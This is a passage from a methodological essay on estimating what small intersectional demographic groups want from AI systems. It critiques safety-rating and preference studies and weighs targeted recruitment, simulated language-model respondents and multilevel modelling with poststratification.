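| East Asian and woman | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 | −0.32 |
| South Asian and woman | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 | 0.22 |
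| Indigenous and high school education or less | 0.97 | −0.44 to 2.74 | 0.12 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. It is the only one that does so among the intersectional model's 35 interactions between race and another demographic attribute. If none of the interactions were real, chance alone would produce about two such intervals on average. A second model, which used experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, showed one more such interaction, a weaker effect of age among East Asian raters.

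Homan and colleagues write that East Asian women are 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, but that figure comes from the interaction term alone. A comparison with White men also needs the terms for being East Asian and for being a woman, and the effect of being East Asian varies by phase. Adding these terms puts East Asian women 0.66 below White men in the first phase but 0.05 above them in the third. East Asian women are 0.52 below East Asian men in every phase, though the pool had only 24 East Asian raters.

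Homan and colleagues read too much into one coefficient when they conclude that race matters only in combination with something else. In the intersectional model, the coefficient for being South Asian applies only to college-educated men in the first phase. In the linear model, which averages over everyone, South Asian raters were clearly more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe. Neither model includes country, so part of that difference may be between raters in India and raters in the United States.

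#### Ten Indigenous raters

The pool included ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to use this identity as a predictor of rating behaviour. To protect the raters' privacy, they combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people into one group, which they acknowledged hides a great deal of variety.

The claim about education is very weak. In the model with experts' harm ratings, Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were estimated to be 3.12 times as likely to call content unsafe, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. About a fifth of all raters had that level of education. If the share was the same among Indigenous raters, the finding depends on two people.

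There is better support for a second claim, that the severity of a conversation affected Indigenous raters' judgements more than White raters'. The estimated chance that Indigenous raters would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by only 11 points. Each person rated many conversations of both kinds, so the model compares each rater's judgements with one another, and a rater who is strict about everything doesn't distort the result. The interval only just excludes zero. The evidence also comes from only ten Indigenous raters, and it doesn't show that Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders respond alike.

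The "Other" category had seven raters. Four were Middle Eastern or North African, two declined to state their race, and one chose "other". Homan and colleagues estimate that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe", and call the difference robust, although the interval (0.89 to 8.28) includes 1. Even a precise estimate would be of little use, because the category combines raters who don't belong to a single population.

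The ratings come from DICES, a public dataset that *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes as having balanced demographic representation. Researchers who reuse it depend on the same few people. For the part with 990 conversations, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists 119 raters, including seven who are Indigenous or Pacific Islanders and two who are non-binary or of another gender. *SimBench* (2025) counts 173 raters for the same conversations and groups them by country, age, gender and education, but not by race.

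### Why more ratings per person don't help

The models also estimate how much raters differ after allowing for their recorded demographics. In the intersectional model, the standard deviation between raters is about 0.81 on the hidden scale. In the null model, which has no demographic information, it is 0.85. Knowing people's race, gender, age and education, and how race combines with the others, therefore removed very little of the variation between them. (Another statistic in the paper credits the demographic terms and phase together with about 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

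If the typical member of a group would call 20 per cent of conversations unsafe, a standard deviation of 0.81 means that about two-thirds of the group's members would each call between 5 and 49 per cent unsafe.

This variation limits how well a handful of raters can represent their group. The table shows the range in which the estimate for the typical member would fall 95 per cent of the time, if each rater had judged so many conversations that the researchers knew their personal rate exactly:

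| Raters from the group | Range of estimates if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3–61% |
| 10 | 9–37% |
| 30 | 13–29% |
| 100 | 16–25% |

If ten raters give 400 ratings each, treating the 4,000 ratings as independent produces a margin of error of about one point, when the real uncertainty is more than ten. The rater terms in a multilevel model prevent this mistake, which is a good reason to use one even without poststratification. Homan and colleagues conclude that, if money is short, it is better to have more raters per conversation and ask each to rate fewer conversations.

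Even when members of a cell disagree this much, a developer can use the cell average to estimate how often the group will find a chatbot's replies unsafe. But a chatbot that treated every member as typical would be too cautious for many of them and not cautious enough for many others.

### Which AI systems people prefer

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a much larger study in which 23,404 people in the United States and the UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four other criteria. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

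The study recruited participants from 22 groups, each defined by one attribute within a country, such as Black Britons or American Republicans, so a participant could belong to several. The United States and the UK each had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were also three political groups in the United States and five in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

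Rankings varied most by age. On average, a language model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

#### A sum of three adjustments

Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. A Bradley-Terry model has the same form as the reward-model formula, with a skill for each competitor in place of a score for each response. Davidson's version adds ties. For models A and B, the advantage of A is

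η = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

where θ is a model's skill across all participants and u is an adjustment for the person making the comparison:

u = u(age) + u(ethnicity) + u(politics)

The chances of each result are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where ν sets how common ties are and Z is the sum of the three numerators. The adjustments are partially pooled. In this respect HUMAINE is closer to MRP than the safety study, where the demographic terms weren't pooled.

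But u has no term for a combination, so the preferences of three groups determine those of a fourth. Suppose that A's advantage over B, with politics held constant, is as follows in one country:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and over | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 18 to 34 | 0.1 | must be 0.4 |

The model lowers A's advantage by 0.1 between the older and younger groups of White people, so it has to do the same for Black people. An advantage of 0.4 means that 69 per cent of young Black participants who pick a winner would pick A. If only 30 per cent of them really did, the model could not match that figure without lowering the adjustment for being young or the one for being Black, which would make its predictions worse for young White people or older Black people.

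#### Testing for interactions with tie rates

Petrova and colleagues checked the assumption by calculating the interactions in how often people in each combination of two attributes declared a tie:

| Combination | Share of variation due to interaction | Largest interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Age and politics, US | 7% | 0.9 points |
| Age and ethnicity, US | 41% | 2.0 points |
| Politics and ethnicity, US | 41% | 1.9 points |
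| Age and politics, UK | 35% | 3.6 points |
| Age and ethnicity, UK | 29% | 2.3 points |
| Politics and ethnicity, UK | 50% | 8.5 points |

Petrova and colleagues read the larger percentages as a sign that some combinations have preferences of their own, but chance could explain much of this. About 11 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie. At that rate, the smallest American cells, with about 170 observations, have a standard error of 2.4 points, more than the largest American interaction. The UK cell for Black supporters of Reform UK has 26 observations and a standard error of 6 points. The researchers do warn that small cells may have inflated the UK figures.

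Tie rates also measure indecision rather than which model people prefer. Two groups could declare ties equally often but prefer opposite models, so the test can't determine whether young Black participants, for example, have distinctive preferences among the 28 models.

Petrova and colleagues left interactions out of the main model mainly because they feared overfitting. Combinations of two attributes typically had 400 to 650 observations, which they considered enough, but combinations of all three had a median of only 105. They also wanted results that were easy to interpret. These are reasonable grounds for a public ranking of AI systems. For estimating small groups, though, partial pooling is designed for cells of this size, and most intersectional cells in PRISM have far fewer than 105 observations.

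#### How the weighting works

HUMAINE's overall ranking uses a simplified form of poststratification. Petrova and colleagues average a model's age adjustments, weighting each by that age group's share of the population. They do the same separately for ethnicity and politics, then add the three averages to the model's skill. This method doesn't require knowing how many people are, for example, young, Black and Republican at once.

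Separate totals are enough here because the model is additive. MRP would calculate the chance of each result for every demographic combination and then average them, but the difference is slight when demographic effects are small. If the model had interaction terms, the researchers would need joint counts.

Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data. Neither country's census records political affiliation, so the weights for it must come from another source, which the paper doesn't name.

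### Fairness judgments and LGBTQ+ identity

HUMAINE didn't recruit by gender, religion or sexuality. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) recorded LGBTQ+ identity. Its 1,000 participants saw pairs of similar and often toxic comments about different groups, such as one about Catholics and one about women. They judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, and guessed what the average American would answer. Each person judged 20 pairs, chosen from those that had divided people most in an earlier study.

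Lerner and colleagues used logistic regression, with a separate term for each attribute and no pooling, interactions or population weights. LGBTQ+ participants' odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.94 times those of other participants, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. When participants guessed the average American's answer, the odds ratio was 1.25, which was significant. LGBTQ+ participants apparently differed from others more in what they thought most people believe than in their own beliefs. Their own answers matched their guesses 73 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any group.

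This is a reason not to assume that every identity comes with a distinctive opinion. But "LGBTQ+" covers several groups, and if gay men and trans women, for example, differed from other people in opposite directions, the differences could cancel out. The dataset had only 12 participations by non-binary people, so the researchers left that category out of analyses involving gender.

Ali and colleagues kept non-binary raters in their regression on the toxicity of AI responses, but the result was equally inconclusive. The estimated odds ratio compared with women was 0.91, and the reported p-value of 0.675 implies an interval from about 0.57 to 1.44. Non-binary raters could have been noticeably less or more likely than women to see toxicity.

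#### Predicting answers at intersections

Lerner and colleagues also trained programs to predict people's guesses about the average American, with extra data from the earlier study. Training on a group's own answers gave no clear advantage. Programs trained on women's answers predicted women's answers with 62.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.7 per cent for those trained on men's. For Republicans' answers, programs trained on Republicans scored 58.9 per cent and those trained on Democrats 58.8 per cent. These scores give equal weight to both possible answers, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Differences between groups can be statistically significant but help little in predicting a member's answer.

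They then divided participants into 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics. A single model trained on everyone's data tended to do worse for intersections with fewer participants. They also had models trained on separate groups vote, which gave each group equal influence regardless of size. Voting predicted significantly better than the single model for nine of the 24 intersections, and significantly worse for none.

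The smallest intersection contained only five people, all non-White Republican women aged 38 or over. Accuracy for this group rose from 44.7 to 54.8 per cent, which is still close to guessing. The reported margins of about 5 points come from repeating the analysis with different random splits of the data, so they don't reflect how five other women might have answered.

Larger collections of ratings exist, but they rarely cover the attributes studied in this kind of research. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues combined five sets of ratings into a dataset called DEMO. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, DEMO matches raters on gender, age, race and education. A researcher could use it to study older Black women but not gay Muslims, because sexuality and religion are not among those attributes.

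### Models trained on uneven groups

The studies so far estimate what groups prefer. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found some evidence that a language model trained on everyone's ratings learns small groups' preferences less well. They trained a small Llama model on PRISM and on Community Alignment with direct preference optimization, a method that tunes a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. They then measured the preference margin, which is how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, the trained model makes the response a person preferred than the one they rejected.

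In both datasets, education groups with few participants tended to have lower margins than average. This was not visible in the overall average because those groups contributed few comparisons to it. The pattern is consistent with the earlier point that groups with more ratings have more influence on a shared score, but the evidence is limited because Imai and colleagues tested on 425 comparisons per dataset. A group that supplied 2 per cent of them would have had eight or nine.

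Their remedy is to let the strength of preferences vary. The standard method uses a fixed number, β, for how sharply people distinguish between a better and a worse response. MixDPO draws β from a distribution that it learns during training:

P(A preferred to B) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

On PRISM, this method raised the margin averaged with equal weight on each group, without lowering the ordinary average. It needs no demographic information, which helps when groups are too small to model or asking about identity would be intrusive.

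But β is always positive, so if A has the higher score, A is the more likely choice whatever the value of β. The formula can therefore represent people who care a lot and people who hardly care, but not a group that prefers B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences and not in their direction. Suppose most people like a religious reply to a question about grief and a small group strongly dislikes it. Under MixDPO, that group's choices would make preferences on the question look weak.

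### Which parts of MRP these studies used

Petrova and colleagues used MRP in a pilot study for HUMAINE. In the pilot, 514 Americans completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals and choosing a gift, using a different language model for each, and rated the experience on 30 scales. The researchers used MRP to turn the ratings into national estimates and repeated simulation to measure the uncertainty of those estimates. They used the results to choose the criteria for the main study, but they give no estimates for intersectional groups.

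| Study | Are group effects partially pooled? | Terms for combinations | Population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety ratings | No, only raters and conversations | Race with one other attribute | None |
| HUMAINE, main study | Yes | None | Separate totals for each attribute |
| HUMAINE, pilot | Yes | Not described | Yes, for national estimates |
| Fairness judgments | No | None in the regression | None |

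None of these studies combined pooled interactions with a joint population table to estimate what people in a particular cell want. Other recent work has not done this either. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates how offensive or polite different groups find a text, but it treats gender, age and education one at a time. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes *DIVE*, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images, for which researchers directly recruited 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity.

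HUMAINE's public data would be a good place to try the full method. A researcher could add pooled interactions to the model and run the hidden-respondent test on combinations of age, ethnicity and politics that have many respondents. Success would show that the method can work on preferences between AI systems, but not how well it works for religion and sexuality, which HUMAINE's groups don't cover.

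## Recruiting more respondents or simulating them with language models

Researchers can use a multilevel model to analyze the answers of ten Indigenous raters carefully, but to get more data they can try to recruit more members of the group or ask a language model to answer in their place.

### An even sample of 30 intersections

Direct recruitment works well for intersections that aren't too rare. *Whose View of Safety?* describes DIVE, a dataset of image ratings by people from 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research recruited 23 to 25 raters for each combination through Prolific and kept 637 in total for its main analysis. Each rater earned $22.50 for judging how harmful about 50 images were, from a set of 1,000. At that rate, paying the raters costs about $540 per combination, or about $16,000 for all 30. With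 a simple random sample, the team would have needed about 2,400 people to get 24 from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

The even sample let the team compare how cohesive different groups are. It divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders:

| Age | All | Black | White | Latinx | South Asian | East Asian |
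|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–27 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 28–43 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 44 and over | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Young raters hardly stand out when grouped by age alone. Black raters of all ages together have a ratio of 1.12, which hides the difference between those under 44 and those over. The ratios for the two younger Black groups are the only ones in the table that remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

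Members of a group with a high ratio can still disagree a lot. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a ratio of 1.39 might correspond to agreement of about 0.33 within the group. DIVE also has little data on how any one cell rates a particular image. It has 31,980 ratings for 1,000 images and 30 cells, an average of about one rating per image from each cell.

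DIVE's cells leave out religion, sexuality and nationality. They include only men and women because the team doubted it could recruit the same number of people of other genders for every combination on Prolific. Adding six religions and four sexualities would increase the number of cells from 30 to 720, which would require about 17,000 raters and $390,000 in payments. A large AI company could afford that, but many of the people it needed wouldn't be on Prolific's panel.

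### How many people a rare group requires

For a margin of error of 5 percentage points on an evenly divided question, a study needs

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384

members of the group. A simple random sample has to include a far larger number of other people to find them:

| Group's share of the population | People to screen for a 10-point margin (96 members) | People to screen for a 5-point margin (384 members) |
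|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 3.84 million |

These figures assume that everyone the researchers contact agrees to answer. At PRISM's rates, researchers would have to screen about 7 million people to find 384 non-binary Muslims born in the UK.

The required number falls somewhat when the group itself is very small, because the sample then covers much of it. If a group has N members in total, a study needs

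384 / (1 + 383/N)

of them. For a group of 500, that is about 218 people, or more than two in five of all its members. Few surveys persuade so many of the people they contact to take part.

Researchers may be able to accept a wider margin of error if they combine recruitment with pooling. In the earlier worked example, a cell's own answers outweighed the model's prediction once it had 38 respondents. Recruiting 40 people from an empty cell would therefore change the estimate a great deal, even though their answers alone would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

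### Cheaper ways to find members

#### Oversampling where members live

Researchers can screen more heavily in places where a group is concentrated. Suppose a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, and half its members live in neighbourhoods with 5 per cent of the population. One person in 100 in those neighbourhoods belongs to the group, so researchers could find 384 members by screening 38,400 people there instead of 384,000 from the whole population.

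That sample would leave out the other half of the group, who may be less observant or more integrated into the majority. Researchers could screen another 72,000 people elsewhere to find about 38 of them, then weight the two halves equally. The 422 interviews would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 138, because the 38 people outside the neighbourhoods would count for half the result. This approach suits some religious and ethnic minorities but helps less with groups scattered across the country.

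#### Panels with stored profiles

Online panels already hold background information on their members, so researchers can invite only those who match. This removes most of the screening cost but limits the study to people who joined. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the population, a panel of 200,000 would include only about 200 of its members, even if they joined at the same rate as everyone else. That is too few for a 5-point margin of error. Paying people with a rare identity to take part also leads some people to claim that identity falsely.

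Researchers can try to adjust for who volunteers. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a version of MRP by Si (2025) that estimates how likely people in each cell are to be in a volunteer sample and uses this as a predictor of their answers. When the population counts for the cells are also estimates, the results vary more, and the method needs a large random sample that includes most of the cells. A cell whose members are hard to find on a panel will probably be missing from that sample too.

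#### Pooling several surveys

Researchers can also combine a group's members from several surveys. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) reports that one wave of a major American panel includes only about 30 Black Republicans. Thirteen independent surveys with 30 each would supply about 390, enough for a 5-point margin of error. Using 13 waves of the same panel instead would mostly collect more answers from the same people.

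The surveys must also have asked the same question and recorded identity in the same way. This is common for long-running questions about abortion or trust in government but rare for questions about chatbots. Combining several years of data gives an average over the period, which could be out of date if views of AI have changed quickly.

#### Recruitment through community organisations

Mosques, support groups and LGBTQ+ charities can reach people who would never join a survey panel. Open, well-publicized surveys can also become very large. The UK government's National LGBT Survey, which ran online in 2017, received more than 108,000 responses. About 7 per cent, or roughly 7,500, were from non-binary people. If only one in 200 of those people were Muslim, the survey would include about 37 non-binary Muslims, which is more than all the Muslims in PRISM. But the survey wasn't about AI, and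 its respondents were self-selected.

People who hear about a survey through an LGBTQ+ charity are probably more open about their identity than average, and more interested in politics. A mosque would reach more observant people, and some gay members might not want to be seen answering. Recruiting through several kinds of organisation can balance some of these biases, but would still miss people who have no contact with any of them.

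Members of the same organisation also tend to think alike, so each additional one adds less information. Suppose ten people from each of four organisations take part, and the correlation between the answers of two people from the same organisation is 0.1. The effective sample size is

40 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 21

Recruiting four people from each of ten organisations would raise it to about 31.

### Asking a language model to answer for a group

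Simulating respondents avoids the need to recruit them. A researcher gives a language model a demographic profile, such as "a gay, non-binary Muslim born in the UK", along with a survey question and its possible answers. The researcher then either records the probability that the model assigns to each answer or runs the prompt many times and counts the results. Both methods produce output that looks like the survey results for a group.

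DIVE tested simulated respondents by having a small Gemma model rate the same images as the human raters. Without demographic information, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with people's ratings. Including each group's gender, age and ethnicity in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still weak. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt didn't raise it further.

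#### Which groups a profile helps

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* compares how 23 open-weight models and human raters judge the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. Each model rated the texts with no demographic profile, with one attribute and with two, chosen from gender, age, race and education. The researchers scored each set of predicted ratings by its similarity to that group's own ratings, from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for a perfect match.

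With no profile, the models' ratings most resembled those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It improved only five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as chatbots, and made five worse.

The losses were mainly for minorities. On offensiveness, giving the instruction-tuned models a demographic profile lowered their similarity to Black raters by 0.074 and to Black women by 0.087. The drop for Black women is equivalent to moving about 35 per cent of the predicted ratings one step further from their real ratings on the five-point scale. A developer would have estimated Black women's ratings better by leaving race and gender out of the prompt than by telling such a model to answer as a Black woman.

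The direction of the changes suggests that the models were relying on stereotypes. The next table converts average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change caused by adding that group's profile to an instruction-tuned model's prompt:

| Group and task | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +5.2 | +8.0 |
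| Women, offensiveness | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Black raters, politeness | +2.8 | +0.3 |

The models exaggerated a real difference in the first row and predicted a nonexistent one in the second. In the third, they moved in the wrong direction. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's results for a single text are very noisy, but these averages cover thousands of texts. The ratings come from DEMO, so they can't be used to measure the size of the errors for gay Muslims.

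#### Profiles with several attributes

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models use all the attributes in a profile. They compared simulated answers from eight models with the real answers of American groups in 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. The groups combined up to three attributes, such as race, religion and party, and had at least 20 respondents each.

Their method relies on the mistakes a model makes for each attribute. If a model exaggerates one opinion among Republicans and another among Black people, its simulated Black Republicans should show both exaggerations. If they show only the first, the model has probably ignored race.

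In 75 to 81 per cent of the comparisons, the errors for one attribute explained the errors for a pair of attributes better than the sum of the errors for both did. Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated that, for GPT-4o-mini, this would happen by chance 40 per cent of the time if the model combined both attributes perfectly, and 84 per cent of the time if it always ignored one. The actual figure was 78 per cent. With three attributes, the models used at most two in at least 90 per cent of cases. Asking the models to consider both attributes or to reason step by step didn't fix the problem.

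The models dropped race and religion especially often, although these had the strongest association with people's real opinions. This flattens the differences between groups. In one example about worry over jobs, GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the same answers for Hispanic people as for Americans in general, although 23 per cent of real Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers to match the general population. The same model can also exaggerate differences, and it made people earning over $100,000 differ from other Americans on worry about bills 2.5 times as much as they really do.

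Newer models were more accurate but had the same problem. On two of the surveys, GPT-5.5's errors were more than a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, yet one attribute still won 79 per cent of the comparisons. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 78 per cent.

Attributes combined much more simply in real groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added the real differences associated with each of two attributes and compared the sum with the group's real answers. On average, about 6 per cent of the group would have had to change their answers to match this prediction, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o-mini's simulation. This strongly supports using an additive prediction, as MRP does, rather than a simulated group. But the result is an average, and the test had far more data on each attribute than PRISM has on non-binary people or Muslims.

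Adding more demographic attributes to the prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five open models on five rating tasks. The models usually agreed best with people when the prompt included one to three attributes, and agreement fell when it included all of them. One task, rating toxicity, recorded whether raters were LGBTQ and how important religion was to them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Mistral's agreement with these raters rose from 0.28 with no profile to 0.32 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation.

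That improvement may be partly luck, because the reported figure is for the best of the 255 possible combinations of the toxicity data's eight attributes. There are 56 ways to choose three attributes but only one way to choose all eight, so comparing the best result at each profile length also favours shorter profiles.

It isn't clear when in training these failures begin. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, profiles harmed minority groups in instruction-tuned models but not in base models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a base version of Llama already dropped race too often, and that instruction tuning hardly changed this. The two studies measure different things, so both findings could be right. If so, switching to a base model might reduce the stereotyping without making the model use every attribute.

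### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Some researchers use a human sample to correct the bias in simulated answers. In this method, called prediction-powered inference, they take a large file of people's demographic details, such as a census sample, and simulate an answer for everyone in it. They also simulate answers for a smaller group of people who have answered the question themselves, and compare the simulated answers with the real ones to measure the simulation's error.

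Suppose the simulation predicts that 60 per cent of people in the large file want a chatbot's opinion on a family quarrel. For 100 people who answered the question themselves, it predicts 58 per cent, but 45 per cent said yes. The simulation is 13 points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate for the large file is 60 − 13 = 47 per cent.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a more general formula:

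estimate = λ × (average of ŷ in the large file) + average of (y − λŷ) among the human respondents

Here y is a person's real answer, ŷ is their simulated answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts. If λ is 0, the estimate is the average human answer. The example above used λ = 1.

Krsteski and colleagues tested the formula on one question about diet and two about economic and political opinions, with 100 human answers to each. Without correction, the four simulation methods had average errors of 35 to 86 per cent of the true value. A crude baseline had an average error of 24 per cent. It repeated people's answers from the day before for the diet question and guessed at random for the other two. With correction and a well-chosen λ, the simulation methods' average errors fell to between 3 and 5 per cent.

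Most of that improvement came from the human answers, which would have given a reasonable estimate without any simulation. A fairer measure is how many extra human respondents would have improved the estimate as much as the simulation did. With 100 people, that number was between one and seven on average, and at most 14, on the diet question. The chosen values of λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the method gave the simulated answers little weight. When the researchers set λ to 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

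Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, got similar results on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Prediction models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12 per cent, and language models by less. The gain depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain:

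effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.1 is equivalent to adding about 220 people to a sample of 2,000, which could save a good deal of money. For a small group with ten respondents, it is equivalent to adding about one.

#### Why the correction fails for an empty cell

Researchers need real answers from non-binary Muslims to correct a simulation of that group. If they have none, the second part of the formula has nothing to average, and they can only use a correction estimated from other people's answers.

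Suppose the simulation is 10 points too high for the whole sample and predicts 55 per cent for non-binary Muslims. Subtracting 10 points gives 45 per cent. If the true share is 70 per cent, the correction increases the error from 15 points to 25, and nobody could detect this from the answers in the data.

Krsteski and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they applied one overall correction to seven subgroups in the diet survey. The error fell in six but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. They had thousands of women's answers to check the estimates against. They warn that if human data are sparse or unrepresentative, correction can move estimates towards the majority pattern and leave those for minorities wrong.

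A few respondents aren't much help either. If the prompt contains only the attributes that define the cell, the simulation predicts the same share for every member. Call this share s. The corrected estimate for the cell is then

λs + (average of y) − λs = average of y

The simulation cancels out, leaving the direct estimate with its full margin of error. The simulation can improve the estimate only if the prompt includes other details, such as age or education, that help explain why members of the cell disagree.

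### Simulated answers as a predictor in MRP

A more modest proposal is to include simulated answers in a multilevel model. Unusual cells often lack good predictors, but a language model can supply a number for every cell, including the empty ones. Researchers can use it in two quite different ways:

- As a prior, the simulated share is the starting estimate for its own cell, and the cell's respondents then pull the estimate towards their answers.
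- As a predictor, the simulated share goes into the regression for all the cells, which estimates from the cells with respondents how closely simulated and real answers are related.

The difference is greatest for an empty cell. With a separate prior for each cell, the estimate is the simulated share, regardless of the data from other cells. When the simulated share is used as a predictor, data from other cells determine how much it affects the estimate. Suppose real shares rise by 4 points, on average, for every 10-point rise in the simulated share. If the simulated share for an empty cell is 20 points above the average, the estimate rises by 8 points. If simulated and real answers are unrelated, the simulation has no effect on the estimate.

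Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared these approaches using a Korean survey of about 8,700 people. Kim used each method to estimate how many people in 14 groups, defined by sex and age, use services such as YouTube and AI tools. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 people, repeated each test 200 times, and also hid each group in turn to test how well the methods predicted it. Two language models, Gemini and EXAONE, generated the simulated answers.

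With 100 respondents, a partial-pooling model without any simulation was as accurate as direct estimates from about 400. None of the planned methods for using simulated answers reliably outperformed it. Using the simulation as a prior did not help with the hidden cells, because its errors stayed the same regardless of sample size. Correcting the simulation with a trend in its errors across age groups worked better, but estimating that trend added noise.

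Using the simulated answers as a predictor worked better. For hidden cells, it improved on partial pooling at every sample size with one language model, and at the smallest sample sizes with the other. Kim added this version after seeing the results of the planned comparison, so it needs a new test.

The gains may not carry over to religion and sexuality. YouTube use varies fairly regularly with age, and most of Kim's hidden cells had neighbouring age groups on both sides. A predictor for non-binary Muslims would be informative about the interaction between the two attributes only if the language model used both. If it used only one, as the models in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's study usually did, the simulated share would mostly repeat its prediction for Muslims or for non-binary people, which the regression already estimates from real answers.

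Kim also found that the simulated population's profiles included nobody under 19, so the simulated teenagers were all 19, while the real ones were aged 10 to 19. The simulation matched real 19-year-olds much better than it matched teenagers as a whole. Before a study begins, researchers can check that the profiles include the people they want to simulate.

Stated margins of error need checking as well. In Kim's tests, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and with partial pooling the shortfall grew as the samples got larger. A researcher could run the hidden-respondent test on Pew's surveys with and without a simulated predictor to see whether the predictor reduces errors for groups whose attributes are associated with opposite answers.

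## Arguments over whether a group's values can be estimated this way

Better predictors and larger samples would make estimates for small groups more accurate, but some objections would still apply. A critic might argue that pooling hides what is distinctive about a group, that one figure can't describe people who disagree, or that predicting people's values can't replace consulting them.

An invented example helps to test these arguments. Nadia is a lesbian Muslim woman who lives in Britain. A British survey of 3,000 people includes 400 Muslims and 60 lesbians, but only two lesbian Muslims. One question asks whether a chatbot that gives relationship advice should mention what the user's religion teaches. The table shows how many women say yes:

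| | Not lesbian | Lesbian |
|---|---|---|
| Not Muslim | 25% | 20% |
| Muslim | 55% | 0 of 2 |

The additive prediction for lesbian Muslims is 55 + 20 − 25 = 50 per cent. If cells typically differ from their predictions by 8 points, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 47 per cent, with a range of 32 to 63. The only two lesbian Muslims in the survey both said no, and their answers lowered the estimate by less than three points.

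### The argument that pooling erases distinctive views

This argument has three premises:

1. People at an intersection can hold views that nobody could work out from the views of people who share only one of their identities.
2. Pooling assumes that such departures are usually small.
3. Pooling changes the estimates most for groups with few respondents, which are often the groups with the rarest combinations of identities.

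If all three are true, pooling tends to remove the distinctive views that researchers hoped to find.

Scholars often cite Crenshaw in support of the first premise, but her account leaves room for additive effects. Cole (2009), in *Intersectionality and research in psychology*, notes that scholars now often contrast additive approaches with intersectional ones, although Crenshaw included the combined effects of race and sex discrimination among the patterns she described. Others treat non-additivity as central, including *Incorporating intersectionality theory into population health research methodology* (2014), which describes the theory as a response to the fact that the effects of gender and race don't simply add up. Gasdaglis and Madva find that scholars give very different answers when asked what the intersectional thesis is about.

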